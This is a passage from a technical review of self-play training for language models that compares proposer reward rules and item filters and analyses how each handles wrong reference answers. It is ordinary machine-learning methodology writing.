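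If all eight rollouts give 12 from the first pass onward, 12's share can't rise, so the condition on rising shares makes the method keep 15 as the reference answer. This does little damage, since no rollout earns a reward for 15, but the item is wasted. The condition tests whether the solver converges on an answer as it improves, not how strongly its rollouts agree now.

Yang and colleagues also had an advantage that a self-generated set lacks, because their problems came from an established collection and had correct answers that the solver could sometimes reach. A solver improving at algebra might converge on √40 for the impossible rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30. That answer would meet both of the method's conditions, so the method would replace one wrong answer with another.

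Replacing a reference answer takes more evidence than discarding it. In another case from *TRUER*, a model that checks candidate answers correctly rejected the most common one, 2, but then accepted the second most common, 1. The correct answer was 501, which wasn't among the candidates.

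## How should the proposer be rewarded?

The simplest way to get harder questions out of a proposer is to pay it for the solver's failures:

proposer reward = 1 − p

Here p is the pass rate. If the proposer also writes the reference answer, this rule rewards it for writing wrong ones. It can generate the question "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" with the reference answer 4,096 and earn the maximum reward of 1, because no rollout will end in 4,096. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time earns only 0.5.

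The proposer usually learns by GRPO or something close to it, so the update depends on how each item's reward compares with the others in its group. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the pass rate, and a group has four items with pass rates of 0, 1/2, 5/8 and 7/8, the first because its reference answer is arbitrary and wrong. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and the advantages are +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18, so the update reinforces only the wrong item. Once every item in the group has an arbitrary answer, they all earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the proposer gets no signal to correct itself. The solver stops learning too, because all its rewards are 0.

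*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this type to general instructions. A learned scoring model rates the solver's responses, and the proposer earns the negative of their average score. There are no reference answers that could be wrong, but the proposer can still earn more by writing prompts that are impossible to satisfy. After 1,000 iterations, one of its prompts was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank.

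In some runs the exchange degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one scoring model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python. To fix this, they had a copy of the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, partly on whether the instruction was clear, and added this rating to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But in their published comparison, which used a different scoring model, the version without the rating did almost as well, winning 40.1% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 40.6% with the rating. So rewarding the proposer when the solver fails doesn't always lead to collapse, at least when the proposer can't write the reference answers.

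### Paying nothing when every rollout fails

Zhao and colleagues keep the rule for Absolute Zero but remove the payment at both ends:

proposer reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for a task with a pass rate of zero, arguing that such a task offers little to learn from. The reference answers come from a Python interpreter, so a pass rate of zero normally means that the task is too hard, not that the answer is wrong. If a proposer wrote its own answers, the same rule would also remove the reward for the wrong answer 4,096.

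Later papers often describe this rule inaccurately. Some summarise it as one minus the pass rate, which omits the part that matters most here, that the reward is zero when the pass rate is zero. *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to questions about satellite images and gives the correct formula, but wrongly states that the reward peaks at a pass rate of one half. It is highest when the pass rate is just above zero. With eight rollouts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success and 0.5 for four.

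Giving the proposer zero when the solver never matches the reference protects against wrong reference answers only if the solver's reward is all or nothing. In GeoX, a solver that has to predict a number can earn partial credit for an inexact answer, and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's average reward. Suppose the image tool behind the reference answer counts 40 buildings where there are only 10. A solver that answers 10 every time never matches the reference, but each response earns 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, so the proposer earns 0.75 for an item with a wrong reference answer.

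Absolute Zero's basic loop of proposing and solving is still in use. *MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds the main stage of its training on it.

### Taking the answer away from the proposer

Systems that use majority-vote answers remove the incentive to write a wrong answer, because the proposer's answer is not used. The reward then has to depend on the agreement rate. Chen and colleagues give the proposer 0 if the solver's answers all agree or all differ, and 1 otherwise. They sample four answers per question, so the proposer earns 1 when the most common answer appears two or three times.

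Their published formula is slightly different. It gives a reward of 0 when no answer matches the majority answer, which can't happen because the majority answer always matches itself. Taken literally, it would give full reward for a question so garbled that the solver gave four different answers. The description of the experiments has the sensible version, in which four different answers get a reward of 0.

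For programming tasks, Chen and colleagues go back to letting the proposer write the answer key, as five unit tests (each an input with its expected output). The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all, and 0 if it passes all of them. This creates a new incentive to make mistakes. When the solver writes a perfect program, the proposer earns 0 if all five tests are correct, but 1 if one expected output is wrong, because the program then passes only four tests.

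R-Zero has a graded rule:

proposer reward = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

Here a is the agreement rate. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and falls linearly to 0 when they all agree. Although the proposer can't gain from a false answer, it can gain from a question that splits the solver's answers. For example, the question about drawing two aces has two readings. If five of ten rollouts take each reading, the agreement rate is 0.5 and the question earns the maximum reward. This incentive may be one reason the share of valid questions in R-Zero fell so far over five rounds.

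### Two rules for proposer-written answers

Zhang and colleagues designed PasoDoble's reward with wrong answers in mind. An item earns

1.1 − p + 0.2 × d

if its pass rate is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The term d measures how much the question differs from recent ones. The extra 0.1 means that a question the solver always gets right still earns something, so it beats a question with an answer the solver never matches. That ordering makes sense, since PasoDoble's always-correct items had the most accurate answers and the items at or below the cut-off had the least accurate.

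Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a bell-shaped reward instead. Their proposer writes both the question and the answer from a document that the solver doesn't see. The reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, which for successes and failures is v = p(1 − p):

proposer reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, which gives a reward of 1. A malformed item earns −0.1. *WIST* later adopted a reward of the same shape for questions drawn from web pages.

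Liu and colleagues' reward counts only whether each of the solver's answers matches the reference, so four matches out of eight earn the same reward whether the other four answers are identical or all different. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that the reward reflects the full spread of the solver's answers, while R-Zero's measures only agreement with the most common one.

### What the rules pay

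The table shows what an item earns under each rule with eight rollouts. PasoDoble's row leaves out the bonus for variety.

| Rule | p = 0 | p = 1/8 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the pass rate | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| PasoDoble | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models (agreement rate) | can't occur | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
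| R-Zero (agreement rate) | can't occur | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The later rules all fix the original problem, since the proposer earns little or nothing for an answer that no rollout matches, but they don't fix the problem of shared mistakes. If half the rollouts make the same mistake as the reference answer, the proposer earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on the rule. It would earn the same for a correct answer that half the rollouts reach, because any formula based only on p gives both items the same reward.

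PasoDoble gives the proposer no reward for an item whose pass rate is just below the cut-off, and the highest reward for one just above it. But among accepted items, those just above the cut-off probably have the least reliable reference answers, because the accuracy of reference answers in PasoDoble rose with the pass rate. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for the accepted items that are most likely to teach the solver a mistake.

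It also helps to hold the question fixed and vary the answer. Suppose eight rollouts on the divisors of 72 end in 12 five times, in 10 twice and in 9 once. A proposer that can attach any answer it likes would earn the following. (Absolute Zero's own proposer can't do this, so its column shows what the rule would pay in a system like PasoDoble.)

| Proposer's answer | Matches | One minus the pass rate | Absolute Zero | PasoDoble | SPICE |
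|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Absolute Zero and PasoDoble rules give the proposer about twice as much reward when its reference answer is the common mistake, 10, as when it is the correct answer. Any rule that gives more reward for a lower pass rate has this flaw at pass rates above its cut-off, because a mistake is often rarer than the correct answer and so has a lower pass rate when used as the reference.

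SPICE's reward does better here because it depends only on how far the pass rate is from one half. If the solver is right at least half the time, all its mistakes together make up at most the other half, so no single mistake can be closer to one half than the correct answer. The proposer therefore can't get a higher reward by using a mistake as the reference answer. It can on harder questions, where the solver is right less than half the time. If two of eight rollouts reach the correct answer and four share a mistake, the reward is 0.82 when the reference is the correct answer and 1 when it is the mistake.

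### How chance changes the incentives

The payments in these tables are for one batch of rollouts, but the proposer learns from many batches, and the number of matches varies by chance. Take an item whose true pass rate is q. Over many batches of n rollouts, Absolute Zero's rule pays on average

1 − q − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight rollouts, this average reward peaks at 0.65, for an item that the solver matches about 26% of the time. Items matched less often have a lower average because many of their batches contain no match and get a reward of 0. With 64 rollouts, the average peaks for an item that the solver matches only about 6% of the time.

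Averaging over batches of attempts has an even larger effect on PasoDoble's rewards. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the cut-off uses six attempts, so an item needs at least two matches to earn any reward. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer, 12, with probability 5/8 and a wrong answer, 10, with probability 1/4. If the reference answer is 10, about 53% of batches contain fewer than two matches, and the average reward is only 0.32, compared with 0.45 if the reference answer is 12. The average reward is highest for an item with a true pass rate just under one half, even though the formula gives the highest reward for a measured rate just above 0.2.

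More attempts would measure the pass rate better, but they would also bring the flaw back. With 64 attempts and the same cut-off, the mistake would earn the proposer about 0.70 on average, and the correct answer 0.48. A designer who increases the number of attempts under this rule should also raise the cut-off, or switch to a reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half.

Absolute Zero's rule favours the mistake even with eight rollouts, by 0.65 to 0.37. SPICE's favours the correct answer, by 0.85 to 0.68.

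### Why aim for one half?

Researchers rewarded proposers for tasks of suitable difficulty long before language models wrote the questions. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer, and to later methods that generated goals for agents automatically. In the robotics version that Chen and colleagues based their method on, the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails. Rewarding failure is safer when the proposer must carry out each task before setting it, which proves that the task is possible, than when it only has to write down a question and an answer.

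The argument for a pass rate p of one half is that the variance of the solver's reward, p(1 − p), is highest there. GRPO's update is proportional to the square root of this variance, and the update in Dr. GRPO, which SPICE uses, is proportional to the variance itself. Other things being equal, the items that the solver passes half the time therefore change it most.

R-Zero and SPICE discourage hard items more than the loss of training signal warrants, though. At a pass rate of 1/8, GRPO's update is still 66% as large as at one half, and Dr. GRPO's is 44% as large. R-Zero's rule gives 25% of the maximum reward at an agreement rate of 1/8, and SPICE's gives 37% at the same pass rate. The stronger penalty may help a system with unreliable answers, since rarely matched answers are more often wrong.

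Huang and colleagues support R-Zero's reward with a result from earlier theoretical work:

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the solver's current behaviour and the behaviour that would be optimal under the reward. The constant β controls how strongly training favours varied output. When p is one half, the solver must be at least a certain distance from the optimum, so it still has something to learn.

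But this is only a lower bound. For an item that the solver always fails, the bound is zero, which gives no information about the distance, so the solver may be very far from the optimum. The actual distance could be largest on items other than those where the bound is largest.

For self-generated items, the more serious limitation is that the "optimal" solver is the one that earns the most reward, and it gives the correct answer only if the reference answer is correct. If the reference answer to the question about 72 is wrongly given as 15, the optimal solver always answers 15, and a pass rate of one half guarantees that the solver can still learn a lot in the wrong direction. The variance argument therefore depends on the reference answers being correct. Where they may be wrong, it identifies the items that will change the solver most, for better or worse.

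R-Zero's p is an agreement rate, and a question on which nine of ten rollouts agree usually has a more reliable majority-vote answer than one on which five agree. By aiming for a p of one half, R-Zero passes over many of its best-labelled questions. The questions it favours give a stronger training signal, but that signal is more likely to push the model toward wrong answers.

### Malformed and repeated questions

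Most systems also check the form of an item before rewarding it. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's program has to run without errors, avoid certain system packages and give the same output twice in a row. An item that fails gets −1. SPICE's penalty of −0.1 applies to items that a program can't parse. For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues describe a reward of 0 for questions outside the required tags, but Liu and colleagues, who reran it from its public code, list a penalty of −1.

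These penalties teach the proposer to produce usable output, but they do little to prevent wrong answers. Absolute Zero's checks do the most, because running the program also produces the reference answer. The other checks cover only format. For example, a proposer could ask for the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30 and give √40 as the answer. This would pass the format checks even though no such rectangle exists.

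The reward should include a separate penalty for repetition, because a reward that depends only on the pass rate is the same for the hundredth copy of a question as for the first, at least until the solver learns it. The proposer can therefore keep writing the same high-reward question. R-Zero groups similar questions in each batch and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. If half the batch consists of near-copies of one question, each loses 0.5. PasoDoble compares the words in a new question with those in recent ones and gives no reward if too many recent questions are similar.

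Both penalties seem to matter. Without the bonus and cut-off for variety, PasoDoble's 1.7-billion-parameter solver averaged 34.67 on mathematics benchmarks instead of 38.27. Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76. A solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer reached 45.01, so removing the penalty eliminated most of the benefit of training the proposer. These are single comparisons, but they suggest that designers should worry about variety at least as much as about the exact curve of the difficulty reward.

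### Comparing the rewards directly

Liu and colleagues compared four proposer rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 35.8 on 11 benchmarks before training. The "threshold" reward is 1 whenever the solver succeeds on some but not all attempts.

| Proposer reward | Overall | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 44.9 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
| R-Zero | 43.6 | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| Threshold | 41.4 | 48.6 | 31.6 |
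| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 48.2 | 30.8 |

The two rewards that peak at one half did best, as the variance argument predicts. But the row for Absolute Zero may not belong in the comparison. Its scores on all 11 benchmarks are identical to those Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on programming tasks and uses no documents. Two separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same 11 scores, so the row probably describes that system, in which case it is little evidence of how well the reward works.

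That leaves three rewards. R-Zero's rule scored 2.2 points higher than the threshold, which is some evidence for favouring items with middling solve rates over treating all partly solved items alike. SPICE's further 1.3 points are harder to interpret. It scored higher than R-Zero's rule on every benchmark, but all 11 scores for each reward come from a single trained model, and a second run might have come out differently.

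Another laboratory's results show how much such scores depend on the setup. *WIST* reports 33.3 for the same base model before any training, 2.5 points below the figure from Liu and colleagues. It also found a much smaller difference between the complete systems: SPICE scored 41.8 and R-Zero 40.6, compared with 44.9 and 39.5 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Part of the reason is that *WIST* gave SPICE only mathematical documents, though Liu and colleagues measured 43.2 for SPICE under the same restriction.

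The comparison also can't show whether any reward led to fewer wrong answers, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure label accuracy. SPICE takes its answers from documents, so its proposer may make fewer mistakes than one that works from memory. The ranking of rewards could differ where wrong answers are more common.

The same gap affects Liu and colleagues' evidence that the questions got harder. They froze a solver at step 200 and gave it questions from later versions of the proposer, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. They interpret this as rising difficulty, and their sample questions do become more complex, but a growing share of wrong reference answers would also lower the pass rate.

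### Is it worth training the proposer?

A proposer that gets no reward can't learn to exploit one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing PasoDoble's proposer and training only the solver. The table shows scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The starting scores were measured after a short stage of supervised training that taught the models the required format.

| Base model | Start | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer |
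|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.01 | 9.11 | 12.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.14 | 21.55 | 22.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.24 | 24.01 | 26.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.63 | 36.05 | 38.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.19 | 32.73 | 33.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.54 | 46.84 | 51.23 |

Training the proposer helped all six models, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, but a frozen proposer already produced between half and nine-tenths of the total gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen proposer's questions, which stop getting harder or more varied, so the solver soon has little left to learn from them. A trained proposer may also help by writing more accurate answers. The experiment can't separate these effects, because freezing the proposer removes all of them at once.

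Absolute Zero also gained little from training its proposer. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8 with a trained proposer, and to 45.4 with one that was only prompted. Zhao and colleagues concluded that proposer training may not be the most critical part of their system.

Chen and colleagues varied how often they updated the proposer, with three training runs for each setting. On linear equations, only updating every five steps gave higher accuracy than no updates (60.0% against 56.3%). Updating at every step gave 55.6%, and updating every ten steps gave 54.6%. They suggest that frequent updates leave the solver too little time to learn from each set of questions.

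A stronger proposer isn't a full substitute for a trained one, however. Liu and colleagues also had a fixed 32-billion-parameter model write questions from the same documents. The four-billion-parameter solver scored 43.0 overall with those questions and 44.9 when it trained as its own proposer. The eight-billion-parameter solver scored 45.6 and 48.7. The larger model presumably gave fewer wrong answers, but it couldn't adjust the difficulty as the solver improved.

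## Which items should the solver be trained on?

Most systems filter items before training the solver on them, and the most common filter drops items on which every rollout earns the same reward. Under GRPO, this filter doesn't prevent the solver from learning wrong answers, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards produces no update anyway.

The filter saves space in the batch for groups that contribute to the update. The best-known version is the "dynamic sampling" of *DAPO* (2025), which keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so without the filter fewer groups contribute to each update and the update gets noisier. In *DAPO*, training with the filter reached the same performance faster.

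Suppose a batch of 100 items has 40 groups with uniform rewards and 60 with mixed rewards, and that 45 of the mixed groups have right reference answers and 15 have wrong ones. If DAPO replaces the 40 uniform groups with mixed groups in the same proportion, the batch will have 75 items with right reference answers and 25 with wrong ones. The update is larger and steadier, but the ratio of right to wrong answers is still three to one. This probably explains why DAPO helped so little when Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong.

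The advantages in a uniform group are zero only because GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average. Bay and Yearick mention an alternative that compares each rollout with a constant. If eight rollouts correctly answer that 72 has 12 divisors but the reference answer is 15, all eight are marked wrong. Under the alternative, the update would then make the correct answer less likely, and dropping the group would prevent that harm.

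*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling raises the average size of negative advantages on hard questions as a side effect. Most wrong rollouts on these questions come from groups in which every rollout is wrong, and dropping those groups removes their zero advantages from the average. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 5%, the average negative advantage grows about 3.3 times, while the average positive one barely changes. The paper concludes that the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has produced and learns too little from its rare right ones. That seems too strong, because only zeros were removed, and the positive and negative advantages in each remaining group still cancel out.

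A fixed number of rollouts also means that the hardest questions are rarely kept. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives hard questions more rollouts, so that at least one is likely to succeed. This helps when the reference answers are right. But if a reference answer is wrong and the solver gives it 5% of the time, it will appear in about 34% of groups of eight rollouts and 81% of groups of 32. With the extra rollouts, the solver would learn from an error that would otherwise have been mostly harmless.

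### Items that come back later

Filtering out never-matched items does prevent wrong lessons when a system stores items and reuses them. In one version of PasoDoble, items that pass the filter go into a buffer, and the solver trains on the buffer repeatedly. Suppose the solver answers 15 on 5% of its attempts at the question about 72. There is a 74% chance that 15 appears in none of the six attempts PasoDoble uses for filtering, in which case the item is dropped. If the item were kept, the chance of 15 appearing at least once over ten later passes with six rollouts each would be about 95%.

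*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, describes a filter applied after each pass through the mathematics problems. The filter removes problems that the model always or never solved, but each never-solved problem has a 10% chance of returning. About 90% of the training samples then contribute to the updates, without the extra rollouts that DAPO needs to refill its batches. Bringing back some hard problems makes sense when the answer key is reliable, but when the proposer supplies the answers, many of the returning problems would have wrong answers.

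*LongZero* (2026) trains models on their own questions about long documents. It keeps a question as soon as the model has given one answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't, and drops it if the first several answers all match or all fail. The filter kept only 13.1% of Qwen3-8B's questions and 17.7% of a four-billion-parameter model's. Many of the questions that the model consistently failed were defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. But a single match is enough to keep a question, so the filter also keeps questions whose wrong reference answer the solver occasionally gives.

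*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) measured how much such a filter misses in SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs for models to fix, with tests that check each fix. The filter drops tasks that the model never solved, and more than half of those had a test that rejected correct fixes. But the flawed tasks it kept accounted for 16.6% of the original training set and 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards.

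In one group, the two fixes that passed had copied a sentence from the project's own fix, and four others failed only the test that checked for that sentence. GRPO therefore reinforced copying the sentence rather than fixing the bug. A test that requires particular wording is closer to an incomplete answer key than to a wrong one, but neither fault can be detected from a pass rate.

### R-Zero's band

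A stricter filter also drops items that the solver rarely matches. *R-Zero* keeps a question only if three to seven of ten rollouts agree with the majority-vote answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use a similar range for ordinary problems, training only on those that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero's filter by removing it:

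| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | 26.34 |
| R-Zero without the filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
| R-Zero with the filter | 49.07 | 31.15 |

In the paper's text, the general reasoning average falls by "over 6 points" without the filter, but in its table the fall is 4.46 points. Even by the smaller figure, the filter accounts for almost all of the model's gain in general reasoning, compared with only about a quarter of its gain in mathematics.

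Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to "implicit quality control", but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Removing the filter also lets in questions on which all ten rollouts agree, which take up space in a short training run. The lower scores could come from wrong answers, wasted updates or both.

The band probably doesn't improve the labels much. A wrong answer that the solver gives 60% of the time has an 82% chance of falling within the band, while a correct answer that it gives 90% of the time has a 7% chance. The lower limit removes some unreliable answers, but the upper limit removes many of the most reliable ones. By R-Zero's fifth round, the questions that passed the filter were valid less often than the unfiltered ones.

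### What PasoDoble's cut-off keeps and loses

PasoDoble has a stronger basis for a cut-off, because the proposer's answer can disagree with the solver's. Zhang and colleagues varied how many matches out of six an item needed. Requiring at least two matches kept about half of the items and raised label accuracy from under 60% to about 80%.

PasoDoble also withholds from the solver the items that it matches every time. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures for the different pass rates allow a rough estimate of what happens to 100 items:

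| Matches out of six | Items | Right answers | Wrong answers | Solver trains on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 15 | 35 | No |
| 2 to 5 | 30 | 22 | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 2 | No |

So the solver trains on about 30 of every 100 items the proposer writes. The main loss is the 15 hard questions in the first row that have correct answers. Leaving out the 18 items in the last row matters little, since the solver can already answer them.

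Much of the benefit in this table does not improve the solver's training. Items with no matches produce no update anyway, so when the solver learns from the same rollouts that the filter uses, the cut-off changes its training only by removing items with exactly one match. Those items deserve suspicion. A single match in six rollouts gets an advantage of +2.24, and if the reference answer is wrong, all of that advantage reinforces a wrong answer.

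The cut-off removes hard items at the same rate whether their answers are right or wrong:

| Solver's true pass rate | Kept if at least 1 of 6 match | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 34% | 10% |
| 40% | 95% | 77% | 46% |

PasoDoble's cut-off removes two-thirds of the items that the solver gets right a fifth of the time, and requiring three matches would remove nine-tenths of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this stricter rule kept about 20% fewer items overall. They estimate that the proposer would need to write 1.25 times as many items to supply the same number with correct reference answers, assuming the stricter rule doesn't improve the accuracy of those answers. If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the factor would be about 1.18.

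These losses matter less when the proposer keeps writing new questions, because a similar question may come up later, when the solver can learn from it. With a fixed set of expensive, well-checked problems, a developer might prefer the opposite rule. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to answer scientific questions with images, kept the problems with a pass rate below 0.4 over ten attempts for reinforcement learning. On PasoDoble's items, that rule would favour the ones whose reference answers are most often wrong.

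### Comparing the two leading answers

The filter in DiagEvo, the system described in *Learning What to Practice*, also takes the runner-up in the vote into account. The solver answers each question 12 times, and the question has to pass two tests:

0.25 ≤ p₁ ≤ 0.75 and p₁ ≥ 1.6 × p₂

Here p₁ is the winning answer's share of the votes and p₂ is the runner-up's. The first test is nearly the same as R-Zero's. The second removes questions with close votes, since another 12 samples might have produced a different winner. If the winner has six votes, the runner-up can have at most three.

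On Qwen3-8B-Base, the second test raised the mathematics average by 1.4 points, to 72.3. Across three runs of the full system, the scores on individual mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the gain is probably more than chance. The exact ratio matters less:

| Required ratio | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 71.6 | 38.4 |
| 1.6 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
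| 2.0 | 71.3 | 38.1 |

The lower scores at 2.0 may mean that the stricter test removed too many questions, although the researchers didn't measure how many it removed. They chose 1.6 using 600 labelled validation questions, so the system needed some human-checked answers to set its filter, though none for training.

A wrong answer can also have a clear lead. Suppose that eight of 12 rollouts make the common mistake on √(x + 6) = x and answer 1, while three give the correct answer, 3. The winning share is 0.67 and the lead is 8 to 3, so the question passes both tests even though its reference answer is wrong. *Learning What to Practice* acknowledges this weakness.

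The second test can also remove a good question. Suppose the correct answer is 3, and five rollouts give 3, four give 1 and the rest scatter. The most common answer is right, but the system drops the question because five is less than 1.6 times four. Practice would help most on questions like this, where the solver's answers are split between the right one and a common mistake. Dropping them may still be worthwhile when nothing checks the vote, because the mistake could just as easily have received the most votes.

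### Correcting the answer instead

When a filter removes an item, it discards a question that may be sound. Yang and colleagues' Online Label Refinement keeps the question and replaces its reference answer with the solver's most common answer. It does this only if that answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and that answer has been the most common one more often than any other over the item's history. Replacement begins after several passes of training, and five passes worked best in most of their tests.

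The table shows how many points the method added to the average over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with plain GRPO on the same data.

| Wrong answers | Gain, inactive errors | Gain, active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The gains vary irregularly, and some of the variation is probably chance, but they are positive in all ten comparisons. At an error rate of 10%, correction raised the score with active errors to 44.0, almost the same as the 44.5 that plain GRPO reached with inactive errors. On a larger set of 4,000 problems with half of the answers wrong, correction also raised the average from 37.8 to 41.4 with active errors and from 40.5 to 46.1 with inactive ones.

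Yang and colleagues also calculate how much correcting wrong answers raises the error rate that training can tolerate. If the method corrects a share Δ of the wrong answers, the tolerable rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − Δ). For example, correcting 40% of the wrong answers would raise a tolerable rate of one-third to about 56%. They assume that the replacement answers are nearly always right.

Like their original threshold, that depends on the correct answer starting out more likely than the wrong reference answer. Otherwise, the reward may strengthen the wrong answer before the correct one can become more likely.

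The method helps a voting system much less, because the reference answer is already the solver's most common answer and there is no independent answer to correct. The method also needs a history of the same question over many passes. R-Zero writes new questions each round, which leaves little time to build one. The method would work better in a system that stores and reuses proposer-written answers, like the version of PasoDoble with a buffer.

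A developer can also combine correction with removal. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) did this for multiple-choice science questions, some of which had no correct option. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 reviewed each item separately. If both found that every option was wrong and worked out the same correct answer, that answer replaced the faulty option. If they disagreed, the item was removed. Human reviewers checked 100 of the results and found an average accuracy of 99.3%. Rewriting an answer requires more evidence than discarding an item, which is sensible because a bad rewrite stays in the training set.

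### Filters or weights?

A filter gives each item a weight of 1 or 0. A system could instead let doubtful items count for less. The difference is largest near a cut-off. R-Zero keeps an item if three of ten rollouts agree on an answer and removes it if only two do. But if 30% of a solver's rollouts give the winning answer in the long run, about 38% of samples of ten will contain fewer than three matches, so whether the filter keeps an item near the cut-off depends a lot on chance.

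GRPO already varies an item's weight gradually with its pass rate. An item with two attempts in ten matching the reference answer gets an update about 87% as large as one with three. But an item whose reference answer is a common mistake gets the same weight as an item with a correct reference answer and the same pass rate.

A better weight would depend on how likely the reference answer is to be correct. In a simple model, a correct reference answer moves the solver one step in the right direction, a wrong one moves it one step back, and every item adds the same amount of random noise. If the answer has probability c of being correct, the average step is 2c − 1. Weighting each item in proportion to 2c − 1 then gives the best signal-to-noise ratio.

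Suppose ten items each have a 90% chance of a right reference answer and another ten each have a 60% chance. The ideal weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The signal-to-noise ratio is 2.24 if all 20 items count equally, 2.53 if only the ten reliable ones are kept, and 2.61 with the ideal weights. Weighting is therefore only slightly better than a well-placed cut-off. Its main advantage is that it avoids the risk of a badly placed one, but it needs a good estimate of c, the chance that an item's reference answer is right. A pass rate alone doesn't provide a good estimate, but an outside tool, such as a program that recomputes the answer, can provide a better one.

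Nemotron-Cascade's 10% chance of return works like a small weight, because a hard problem that the model never solves still appears occasionally. This avoids a permanent decision about whether the problem is too hard.

Yang and colleagues tried a gentler method, which treats all items alike and penalizes the model for becoming too confident. With half of the answers wrong and active, the penalty raised the mathematics average by only 1.1 points, while correcting the answers raised it by 6.4. On the science and general knowledge benchmarks, the penalty scored 56.2, compared with 53.9 for correction and 49.1 for plain GRPO. Correction helped most on the kind of problem the model trained on, but the penalty did more to protect its other abilities, so a developer could use both.

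### How developers select problems at scale

AI companies' reports on their models describe filters on much larger collections, mostly of existing problems. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems. Removing incomplete problems and those whose answers a program couldn't check left 501,000, and filtering by difficulty left 38,000.

The difficulty filter had two stages. An existing model first attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed the problems it never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used it to reassess the difficulty of the whole original collection, again with 16 attempts per problem. The second stage recovered many hard problems that had been removed because the first, weaker model couldn't solve them.

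Mistral again removed the easiest problems and those that remained unsolved. Each remaining problem had at least one attempt that matched the key. From these, Mistral dropped the problems on which most attempts agreed on a different answer. For instance, if ten of 16 attempts at the problem about 72 end in 12 and two end in the key's 15, the filter removes the problem. This catches active errors that a minimum of one match would leave in.

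The test may also remove problems that have a correct reference answer but a common wrong one. Mistral had half a million problems to choose from, so it could do without them. A proposer can easily replace a lost question, so the test would also suit a system like PasoDoble.

For programming problems, Mistral corrected some answer keys. It ran the collected solutions on every test and discarded tests on which their outputs disagreed too much. If the solutions mostly agreed with one another but none matched the expected output, Mistral replaced the expected output with the most common result. This vote used contest solutions, which are less likely to share a mistake than several rollouts from one model.

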